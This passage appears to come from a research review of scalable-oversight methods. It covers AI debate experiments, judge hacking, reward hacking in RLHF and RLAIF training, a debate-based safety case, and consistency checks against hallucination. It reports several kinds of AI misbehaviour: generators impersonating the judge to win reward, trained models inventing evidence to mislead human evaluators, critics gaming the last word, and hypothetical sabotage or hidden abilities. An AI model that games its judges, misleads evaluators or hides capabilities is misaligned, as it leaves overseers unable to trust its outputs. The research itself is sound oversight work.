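| GPT-3.5 | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

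GPT-3.5's improvement had a p-value of 0.037, so a difference this large would appear in about 4% of such experiments if debate had no effect. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to learn from the arguments, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had no expertise gap to close. The results for the two judges between them in ability are the most informative about oversight, and they suggest that debate has a small benefit or none.

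The researchers suspect that the judges' training was partly to blame, because developers train models to answer questions directly and judging an argument may be an unfamiliar task. Neither extra rounds nor having the debaters choose the most persuasive of four drafts made a clear difference. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either made no difference or lowered its accuracy. Stronger debaters improved the verdicts mainly on the reading tasks, where the judge depended on them for information.

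Debate looked more useful when the stronger model chose which answer to defend. On the text questions with nothing hidden, the stronger model chose correctly 84% of the time. Judges rejected its wrong answers far more often when an opponent argued against them, but they also rejected more of its right answers. The judge that did best with debate was about as accurate overall with open consultancy. Kenton and colleagues still prefer debate for training because it would reinforce fewer of the stronger model's mistakes.

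*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes similar debates about common misconceptions, again with no information hidden from the judge. The judge did better as its general capability rose, while more capable debaters were no more successful. This is encouraging if developers can keep supplying capable judges. But a more capable judge is also more likely to know the answer already, which does not help with claims whose truth no available overseer knows.

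### Non-programmers judging code

The puzzle about 22 and 222 comes from a trial at New York University described in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*. Five people who could not program saw a function, an input and two possible outputs. In debates, one model defended each output. In consultancies, a single model defended an output chosen at random. The judges could question the models and use a search engine.

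| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Easier problems, with GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 10 right | 10 of 10 right |
| Harder problems, with Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 right | 9 of 10 right |

Both wrong verdicts in the first set of debates were about the base-3 puzzle. Ten sessions of each kind are too few to compare the methods. A more basic problem was that consultants defending wrong answers almost never fooled the judges. The researchers needed this to happen often, because they wanted to imitate an AI system that could exploit a person's ignorance.

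In one consultancy, the function counted sentences that begin with "I", and its input was "Hello world". The consultant had to defend the answer 1. When the judge asked for a justification, the consultant appealed to an "abstract evaluative condition" in the code. The judge took this vagueness as a sign that the answer was wrong. Another judge worked through the program by hand.

Claude 3 Opus refused to help if its instructions mentioned misleading anybody, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the right answer. Harder questions did not solve this, because the model defending the right answer also made mistakes on them. The trial therefore stopped after two rounds. The postmortem presents the trial as a failure to build a valid test, because today's helpful and honest models were poor stand-ins for a deceptive expert.

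The judges also made little use of the search engine. Some searched for variable names, which programmers choose freely and which therefore mean nothing outside the program. In principle, a dishonest debater could invent a consistent but false set of rules for the programming language, and a judge who knew none of the real rules could detect the deception only by looking one up.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

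Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, used a form of debate that doesn't require a model to lie convincingly. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, solves a problem as well as it can. Another copy, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree with it. They may then exchange rebuttals, and a weaker model from the same family judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer explains its solution and there is no critic.

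The first experiments covered programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. They used five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. Debate improved the judge's score by 14 to 16 points on three pairings and had no clear effect on the other two. One of the three gains fell to 7 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. They later added three pairings on competition mathematics, two of which showed a gain over consultancy.

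The score is macro-F1, which rates the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averages the two ratings. It penalises automatic agreement. If 61% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts them all has an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of 0.38. In the table, "solution only" means the judge saw no further explanation or criticism.

| Task and models (strong / judge) | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
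|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Grid puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Code, Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Code, gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Code, Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Maths, gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
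| Maths, Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

In mathematics, debate did better than consultancy partly because consultancy misled the judges. All three judges did worse after hearing the proposer explain its solution than after reading the solution alone, because the explanation persuaded them to accept more wrong answers. The gpt-oss judge did better with debate than with consultancy, but no better than with the solution alone.

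Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a benefit: the critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. Suppose a critic claims that a program fails when its input is an empty list. The judge can check this by tracing what the program does with an empty list. A judge who instead treats the criticism as testimony will report that the critic found a fault and weigh that against the proposer's denial.

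In the three successful pairings from the first experiments, the critic was clearly better than a judge who had seen only the solution. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good. The researchers also reviewed a sample of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had done its own checking. With full debate, the successful judges had done so in at least 91% of cases. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of cases after consultancy but only 31% after debate, perhaps because it relied on the critic to do the checking. For the smallest Qwen judge, the rate fell from 67% to 53%.

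Both conditions failed on the same two pairings, so we cannot tell from the experiments whether either condition would be enough on its own. Five pairings, or eight with mathematics, are very few to support a rule about when debate works. A developer would also need questions with known answers to find out whether the critic is better than the judge.

The successful judges also may not have decided independently. With the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall, the share of cases it classified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics go wrong more often on hard questions, which explains some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was largely rubber-stamping the critic's opinion, in which case its verdicts would be only as reliable as the critic. The high rates of checking do not rule this out, because the researchers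 measured them only on correct verdicts. Recchia and colleagues suspected people of a similar habit.

In the successful pairings of the first experiments, the judge reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. The judge may have needed only to know where to look. This is useful in practice because a single critique takes less work than a longer exchange, but it means the experiments did not show the process that debate's theory relies on, in which an exchange narrows a large dispute to one small point.

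Julian Michael, who led the 2023 experiment with skilled human debaters, worried in the comments that macro-F1 might favour debate because consultancy makes judges agree more often. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy figures, which showed smaller gains in all five cases, between 2.5 and 10.9 points, that were still statistically significant. Michael also argued that a critic free to agree with the proposer is not really an opponent, and that oversight research should test adversarial debate. The researchers accepted that their version was collaborative. Their results support giving a weak judge a good second opinion, but provide little evidence about an adviser that is trying to deceive.

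### People who already have an opinion

Michael and colleagues warned that their judges had no prior opinions about the stories, and that debate might work differently on subjects where people have strong views. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested this with 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The participants were 34 people who accepted the scientific mainstream and 34 sceptics. They judged each claim true or false, heard GPT-4o argue for one side or both, and judged it again. They could ask questions along the way.

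| Participants | Consultancy, before and after | Debate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| Mainstream | 63% → 56% | 64% → 71% |
| Sceptical | 59% → 64% | 62% → 69% |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Final accuracy was higher with debate than with consultancy, by 15 points among mainstream participants and 4.7 points among sceptics. The difference among sceptics was not statistically significant (p = 0.2), and more than half of it existed before they heard any arguments.

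The consultant argued for a randomly assigned answer and easily swayed participants. When they began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49% kept their answer. When they began with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, 75% changed their minds. Debate particularly helped mainstream participants keep a right answer, which they abandoned in 9% of debates and 23% of consultancies.

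The judges' confidence was also more reliable after debate than after consultancy. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. Debate scored 0.23 and consultancy 0.34. Judges would have scored 0.25 by answering 50% every time, so their stated confidence after consultancy was less accurate than if they had done that.

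Besides lacking expertise, the judges started without the reference sources that the models cited, so some of the benefit may have come from new evidence.

### A larger trial without reference sources

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. For each subject they wrote ten pairs of statements, each pair with one true and one false. Claude Opus 4.5, which was given no private documents, argued for the statements in three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers divided 507 non-experts among five versions of the experiment, and each participant judged one dialogue. About half began with a correct general belief about the subject and half with a false one.

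| Version | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, followed by a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |

The rise in accuracy with debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the debate and consultancy groups had different initial accuracy. Each question had two answers, so guessing would score 50% on average, and the debate group started almost 9 points below that. Its accuracy would have been expected to rise by that much even if its members had ignored the debate and chosen their second answers at random.

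The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. Coin tosses would produce at least 53 right answers about 9% of the time. The final gap between debate and consultancy, about 9 points, could also easily arise by chance in groups this small. The experiment is good evidence that people's answers became more accurate after a debate, but weaker evidence that debate enabled them to tell true statements from false ones.

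The third row shows whether a corrected belief carries over to a related question. Someone might conclude from a debate about American policy in the 1970s that supersonic airliners existed, and then face a question about an accident in 2000. Carro and colleagues say the benefit transferred, because accuracy was almost the same as on the question the models had debated. But after correction for the number of tests, the comparison with chance gave p = 1.0, which is no evidence of an effect. The difference between the two debate groups could plausibly have been anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the experiment could have missed a substantial loss in transfer.

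The statements are another weak point, because the researchers wrote them and no experts in the subjects checked them. The researchers also describe the task as structurally simple, since it depended on unfamiliar facts rather than long chains of reasoning.

### Model judges with and without false beliefs

Debate was less helpful when Carro and colleagues used models as judges. Before reading the debates, and without instructions about what to believe, most of the commercial models answered about 85% to 93% of the questions correctly. After reading them, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a change that was not statistically significant. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%, about what guessing would give.

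The researchers then instructed models to adopt a true or a false general belief about each subject. With false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before debate and 8% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. The researchers also told the models to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so these results partly reflect how each model balanced two competing instructions.

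Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. This would fit the large gains in experiments with hidden stories, where the judge has no earlier belief to give up. They also suspect that debate works best when the gap in ability is moderate, as Kenton and colleagues' results hinted. Human judges are an exception, because they were presumably much less expert than the debaters and still seemed to benefit.

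Beliefs assigned to a model may not be a good substitute for human ones. When researchers in the COVID-19 study gave GPT-4o their participants' beliefs and demographic details, it was right after 78.5% of debates, compared with 70.1% for the participants. A model playing a sceptic still has access to whatever it learned about masks and vaccines in training. The judge and the debaters in that experiment were also the same model, so there was no gap in ability between them.

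### Winning by style

A debater can also gain votes in ways that have nothing to do with being right. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with detective stories. One model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches in one of four styles:

- anchoring, which builds the case around information the judge met early on
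- fallacies, such as presenting two options as if there were no others
- jargon, which adds technical or legal language without adding substance
- verbosity, which makes the case longer and adds an extra supporting reason.

Each style was applied to the true accusation in some dialogues and to the false one in others. Each of 369 people judged one dialogue. Across all four styles, verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used the style (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This shift is measured in either direction from the middle, so moving the style from one debater to the other would change the vote by about 17 points.

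No single style had a statistically significant effect. The estimates ranged from 7 points for fallacies to 11 for verbosity, and each was based on a fraction of the participants. The experiment therefore cannot show which style is dangerous, or whether all of them are.

The 8.6 points may also overstate how much such styles usually matter. Before the human trial, Liu and colleagues showed every rewritten dialogue to six language models. They kept a dialogue only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the rewritten side and none changed away from it. Otherwise, they regenerated it. This selection is a reasonable way to imitate a debater that searches for whatever works, but it does not measure the effect of ordinary verbosity or jargon. Also, only one side used a style in each dialogue, whereas two debaters in training might both learn the same tricks and cancel some of each other's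 advantage.

People who noticed the manipulation seemed to resist it. The 88 participants who correctly identified which side was using a style voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Those whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Neither comparison was randomised, so more careful readers may simply have done better at everything.

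Judges were also right more often when the true accusation came first (63%) than when it came second (41%). Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order, but there were only four stories, and within each story the same side always spoke first. Two stories with a stronger case against the culprit could have produced the same pattern.

The judges had not read the stories, so this was partly an information gap as well. They relied on the debaters for the facts, although both models had instructions not to invent any. A judge with the full story might have been harder to sway.

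### Whether a jury would be harder to exploit

Judge hacking means winning verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. If one judge is impressed by jargon and another by length, a debater has to find an argument that works on most of the jury.

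The benefit of using several judges depends on how much their weaknesses overlap. Suppose a misleading argument has a 30% chance of fooling any one judge. If seven judges err independently, it fools a majority about 13% of the time. If they all share the same weakness, it still fools a majority 30% of the time, so the six extra judges don't help. A jury can also do worse than a single judge, since an argument with a 60% chance of fooling each of seven independent judges fools a majority 71% of the time.

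Carro and colleagues tried several kinds of panel. For people, they combined individual verdicts into group votes, one set from before the debates and one from after. The groups' accuracy rose from 43% to 62.5%, or from 46% to 65% when more confident people's votes counted for more. These were the highest final accuracies in the human experiments. But most of the rise came from the debates themselves, since individuals in the same data were right 61% of the time afterwards. Majority voting added about one point to that, and confidence-weighted voting added about four.

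The weighting probably helped because people's confidence was some indication of whether they were right. People who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time. Discussing the debate in groups for three to ten minutes did not improve accuracy, which stayed at about 62% to 63%.

Panels of models mostly failed to help. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Even when two of the three copies started with a true general belief, accuracy fell from 93% to 82%. In discussions without forced agreement, judges in the minority tended to give in. Judges with a true belief abandoned the right answer 26% of the time, and those with a false belief moved to the right answer 18% of the time. Panels of seven copies did no better than panels of three.

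Diversity seems to have helped. Panels of seven judges drawn from five models improved from 58% to 64% during discussion, while panels of seven identical models slipped from 51% to 48%. In the mixed panels, judges with false beliefs were also more likely to be persuaded to change their minds than judges with true ones. This fits the argument for diverse juries, and shared errors among models are a problem well beyond debate. But the mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so it is unclear whether the mixture of models was responsible. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in mixed panels, although it had worked better than consensus in panels of identical models.

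None of these panels faced a debater trying to exploit them. The models defended fixed statements, had no information about the judges' beliefs, and had no chance to learn which arguments won. Voudouris and colleagues think the crucial case is the worst one, in which a debater can search many possible claims and arguments for one that most of the jury will accept. A panel that does well against an ordinary debater could still be misled by this kind.

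## Using a fallible judge's verdicts as the training reward

In most of the experiments described so far, the advisers did not learn from the judge's verdicts. When the verdict is the training reward, even a mistake that the judge rarely makes can become common, because training rewards the model for outputs that cause it.

Suppose 1% of a model's answers include a claim that an expert has checked them. The judge accepts 90% of these answers and 60% of the rest. If each round of training scales the frequency of each kind of answer in proportion to its acceptance rate, the ratio of answers with the claim to answers without it grows by a factor of 1.5 per round. The claim appears in more than half of the answers after 12 rounds and in 97% after 20. But a test of the judge on 100 answers before training would have included only about one answer with the claim.

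Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the task well. Judge hacking is one form of it. The judge may be a person, a language model given instructions, or a "reward model" trained to predict what people would approve of.

### An early experiment with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has this effect. They trained two small models, both now obsolete, one to answer questions about QuALITY stories and the other to write programs.

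Human verdicts were too expensive to collect during training, so the researchers used automatic rewards instead. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts about similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

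Afterwards, 35 readers and 10 computing students judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes and could see the story, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for such arguments | +6.0 points | 41% → 65% |
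| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 47% → 70% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 30% → 48% |

Training hardly changed the models' actual accuracy, but afterward they invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the training code. The code cut the stories to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. By their estimate, at least 86% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models did not see the story. The model being trained therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to be persuasive.

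When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full stories, a newer model and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They covered only one of the three settings and used no human evaluators. The reward hacking also disappeared when they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, so the missing text cannot be the whole explanation. The original study's first author told them that the reward model lacked the story because human judges in earlier debate experiments had lacked it too. However, those judges had verified quotations.

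The critics accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment measured how strong that incentive is in ordinary training. The experiment is still relevant to unverifiable claims, because a reward model without access to the story is in much the same position as an overseer without a source.

### Training a critic alongside the model

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent can protect the judge during training. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model's verdicts supply the reward. A round of training went like this:

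1. A generator solved a competition-style mathematics problem and wrote out its solution.
2. A critic read the solution and wrote a short critique.
3. A weaker judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct.
4. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. With six votes out of eight, the generator got 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
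5. Training updated the generator and critic, which were the same model with different instructions. The judge never changed.

The generator and critic came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family, and the judge was the smaller Flash Lite. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The generator solved slightly fewer at first but soon overtook the judge. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

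They compared this with two other kinds of training. In the single-player baseline, the judge saw the solution without a critique. In the other, the generator earned its reward by matching the correct answer, which shows roughly how well it could do with a perfect judge.

In all three cases, the product of training is the generator's first answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post with the same title as the paper, write that developers would discard the critic afterwards. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney and accept that it may lie, as long as the generator learns to give correct answers.

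### Measuring whether the judge still tracks the truth

A rising reward can mean that the generator is getting better or that the judge is getting worse at spotting errors. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues measured the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Let *TP* be the number of right answers the judge accepts and *FN* the number it rejects. Let *FP* be the number of wrong answers it accepts and *TN* the number it rejects. Their measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is

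(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

The correlation between verdicts and truth is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 60 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones, which gives a correlation of 0.52. After more training, the generator is more convincing but no more accurate, and the judge accepts 68 right answers and 27 wrong ones. The average reward has risen from 70% to 95%, while the correlation has dropped to 0.15. The judge's accuracy has fallen only from 80% to 71%, because most answers are right and so accepting nearly all of them is usually correct.

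Similarly, in the single-player baseline, the reward kept rising while the correlation fell steadily, and the generator's accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the correlation persisted for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered

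(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7, or about 45%

of what the developer loses by relying on the judge instead of the correct answers. This percentage is fairly uncertain because both differences are small. If the peak with a critic were really one point lower, the share would be under a quarter. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that the critic raised the peak at 99.87%, but note that the calculation is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

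The levelling off of accuracy matters more than the extra two points. Someone training on unverifiable claims cannot measure accuracy to pick the best version of the model. They see only the reward, which in the baseline kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. If accuracy stays near its peak, the choice of when to stop training matters much less.

Some of this stability may come from slower learning, since the researchers used a learning rate four times lower with the critic and only about half of each batch trained the generator. But accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and did not collapse afterwards, which suggests the critic did more than delay the decline.

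### How the generator fooled the judge

In the baseline, the generator began inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge's written responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Tricks like these may spread quickly because they work on almost any question, while mathematical skills are more specific. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, reward hacking appeared sooner.

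With a critic, the generator did not develop the same habits, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out skipped steps, but also to quibble over the wording of problems. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, which it did often early in training but rarely by the end, because it received no reward for agreeing.

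The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fifty words, and the generator learned to fool it faster. Adding one critique helped. Letting the generator answer the critique helped more, and brought its accuracy almost to the level it reached with the normal judge and a single critique. However, the critic often invented quotations, and the generator replied in capital letters.

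Two simpler remedies made matters worse. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Making the generator write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and accuracy then fell more steeply than in the baseline.

### Why the critiques needed a word limit

In early trials with no length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the generator's accuracy collapsed. If the judge rejects nearly everything, a correct solution gets little more reward than a wrong one.

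Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, but they may also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think hacking by the critic is the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. The critic has an advantage because it can tailor its attack to a solution the generator has already written.

A further test suggests the judge was part of the problem. The researchers trained critics with access to the correct answers. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge gave inconsistent verdicts or tended not to change them.

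### An experiment in which the critic misled the judge

Another team trained debaters on competition mathematics in 2026 and got a less reassuring result. The generator became more accurate, and with a weak judge it did better than a generator trained without a critic. But the judge became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones, because the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language. In a four-turn version, the critic first agreed that the solution looked correct, then denounced it in the last turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

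Accuracy could rise even as the judge got worse, because a judge that accepts, say, 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones still rewards right answers more often. The danger is that the critic eventually eliminates this difference. The published results come from a single random seed and about a hundred training steps, so they don't show whether that would happen.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast to task difficulty. The other team's model could solve most of its problems before training, and its stronger judge could identify most correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the team handicapped the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues' own generator and critic both had more to learn.

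That may be right, but the word limit is at least as plausible an explanation. The other team's critiques could also run to 768 tokens, several times the length that Kenton and colleagues allowed. When Kenton and colleagues removed the limit, their own critic came to dominate. Nobody has varied the difficulty and the word limit separately. The other team blamed the rules of the game, which always reward the critic for a rejection and give it the last word, but Kenton and colleagues' main version has the same two features.

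### Whether the critic has to learn

When Arnesen and colleagues trained models to argue about stories hidden from the judge, the judge became more accurate with trained debaters but not with trained consultants. The debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as they had before training, while the consultants appeared to quote less. The debaters' success also carried over better to a second judge, which suggests that the consultants had learned tricks that worked only on the first.

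It is less clear that the critic itself needs training. In Kenton and colleagues' early trials, a fixed critic was no better than no critic. But the research group Arcadia Alignment found in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) that an untrained critic was often enough. The group imitated training by sampling many solutions and keeping the ones the judge scored highest. This selection reduced accuracy on programming problems, but adding a critique prevented this. Selecting the most effective critiques as well made no measurable difference.

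The two findings may be compatible. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 problems in its main tests, and choosing among ready-made solutions rarely reveals a trick the model seldom uses. Training can make such a trick common, and a fixed critic cannot learn to expose it.

### What a safety case based on debate assumes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. A developer would have to defend four claims:

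1. Training has taught the models to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. Models that play this well give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
4. The agent cannot do unacceptable harm with that few errors.

These claims depend on several assumptions. The models must not practice exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain strategies in training so that rewards cannot reinforce them. The debate protocol must keep a debater from winning with obfuscated arguments. People, or the models that imitate their judgments, must not make too many systematic errors. For the method to be useful, small changes in those judgments must leave most conclusions unchanged. Finally, the work must be low-stakes, meaning that it takes many bad actions to cause serious harm.

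The training experiments bear most directly on systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training. The generator's impersonations and the critic's long attacks exploited errors that did not average out, and a judge that had seemed adequate became unreliable once models trained against it. Kenton and colleagues' results show that an opponent and a word limit can contain such errors on mathematics problems, but not that the remaining errors are rare enough for a safety case. Even at its best, the generator trained with a critic got a quarter of the problems wrong, though the generator trained on the correct answers got nearly as many wrong.

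There is also some evidence on the first claim. Kenton and colleagues matched generators and critics from slightly different points in training and found little consistent improvement after the first 40%. This suggests that training had settled, but there might be a better strategy that neither the generator nor the critic had tried.

In a test related to exploration hacking, the researchers instructed the generator to give wrong answers. The generator soon learned during training to ignore this instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. A model that follows an instruction to be wrong is not deliberately hiding what it can do. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model isn't deliberately hiding its abilities.

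The mathematics experiments provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments and none about whether real research is low-stakes. The fourth claim depends heavily on the error rate. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a run, and sabotage requires at least five bad ones. If errors are independent, sabotage is possible in about 0.3% of runs at a 1% error rate, but in about 56% at a 5% rate. An agent that deliberately saved its errors for one run would be more dangerous than this calculation suggests. Buhl and colleagues propose resetting the agent and its data centre after each run to make coordination harder.

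Buhl and colleagues have prover-estimator debate in mind, a different game from the one Kenton and colleagues trained on. *When Debate Fails*, by Guan and Hou, describes the first full test of prover-estimator debate with reinforcement learning and language models. The results did not match the theory's predictions, even though Guan and Hou had designed the rewards to fit its assumptions.

### Use by AI companies

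Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI companies to use current models as judges when training the next generation, because people cannot read task attempts that run to millions of tokens. People would instead set the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol. Bodkin and colleagues, writing in October 2026, knew of no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol such as debate in production. Companies may use such methods without saying so, but there is no public record of how debate performs outside research experiments.

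## Asking again: agreement between samples and between models

Debate requires an opponent, a judge and usually several long arguments. An overseer can check a claim with much less work by asking a model the same question several times and seeing whether its answers agree.

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software that runs it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, explain that known facts tend to recur between samples, while invented details tend to vary. A model completing "Lionel Messi is a" will write "footballer" almost every time, because it has probably seen that fact often in training. For "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally probable, so the model may write a different one each time.

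### Comparing an answer with other samples

SelfCheckGPT uses this idea to check long answers sentence by sentence:

1. The model answers a question with the randomness turned off.
2. It answers the same question 20 more times with the randomness on.
3. For each sentence of the first answer, a language model says whether each of the 20 samples supports it.
4. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The average is the sentence's score, and a high score suggests that the model made the sentence up.

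If 4 of the 20 samples support a sentence and 16 do not, its score is 0.8.

Manakul and colleagues tested this on 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people, written by the long-obsolete GPT-3. Human annotators found inaccuracies in 73% of the sentences. A passage's average score had a correlation of 0.78 with the annotators' ratings, compared with at most 0.58 for measures based on the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to its own words. Four samples worked almost as well as 20. But when they replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the Wikipedia article, the correlation rose to 0.86, so using a source still worked better where one existed.

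SelfCheckGPT gives a sentence the same score whether the other samples contradict it or just don't mention the subject, so it may flag a true detail that the model seldom includes.

### Measuring disagreement in meaning

Two samples can also use different words for the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group answers by meaning before they measure disagreement:

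1. The model answers the question ten times.
2. A language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together as answers to a question about France's capital.
3. A program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group *c* to get *P*(*c*).
4. It calculates the semantic entropy, which is −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*), summed over the groups.

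If the overseer cannot see the model's probabilities, *P*(*c*) can simply be the share of samples in each group, which works about equally well.

Suppose an overseer asks a model ten times when the ferry from Varnes arrived. Five answers say 10:30, three say 10:40 and two say 10:55. The semantic entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03.

Ten different answers would give the maximum entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30. Suppose the model has read the arrivals log but missed a correction on the next line. The ferry arrived at 10:50, but all ten answers are 10:30. There is only one group, so the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, which is the best possible score, and the wrong answer passes.

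Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models' answers to questions about trivia, general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. The models had no text to consult. The researchers used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79. Entropy calculated without grouping the answers by meaning averaged 0.69, as did two methods that learned from labelled examples.

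The method can separate answers that are compatible. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method put the two answers in different groups and treated the model as uncertain. Whether two answers count as the same depends on how precise an answer the question needs.

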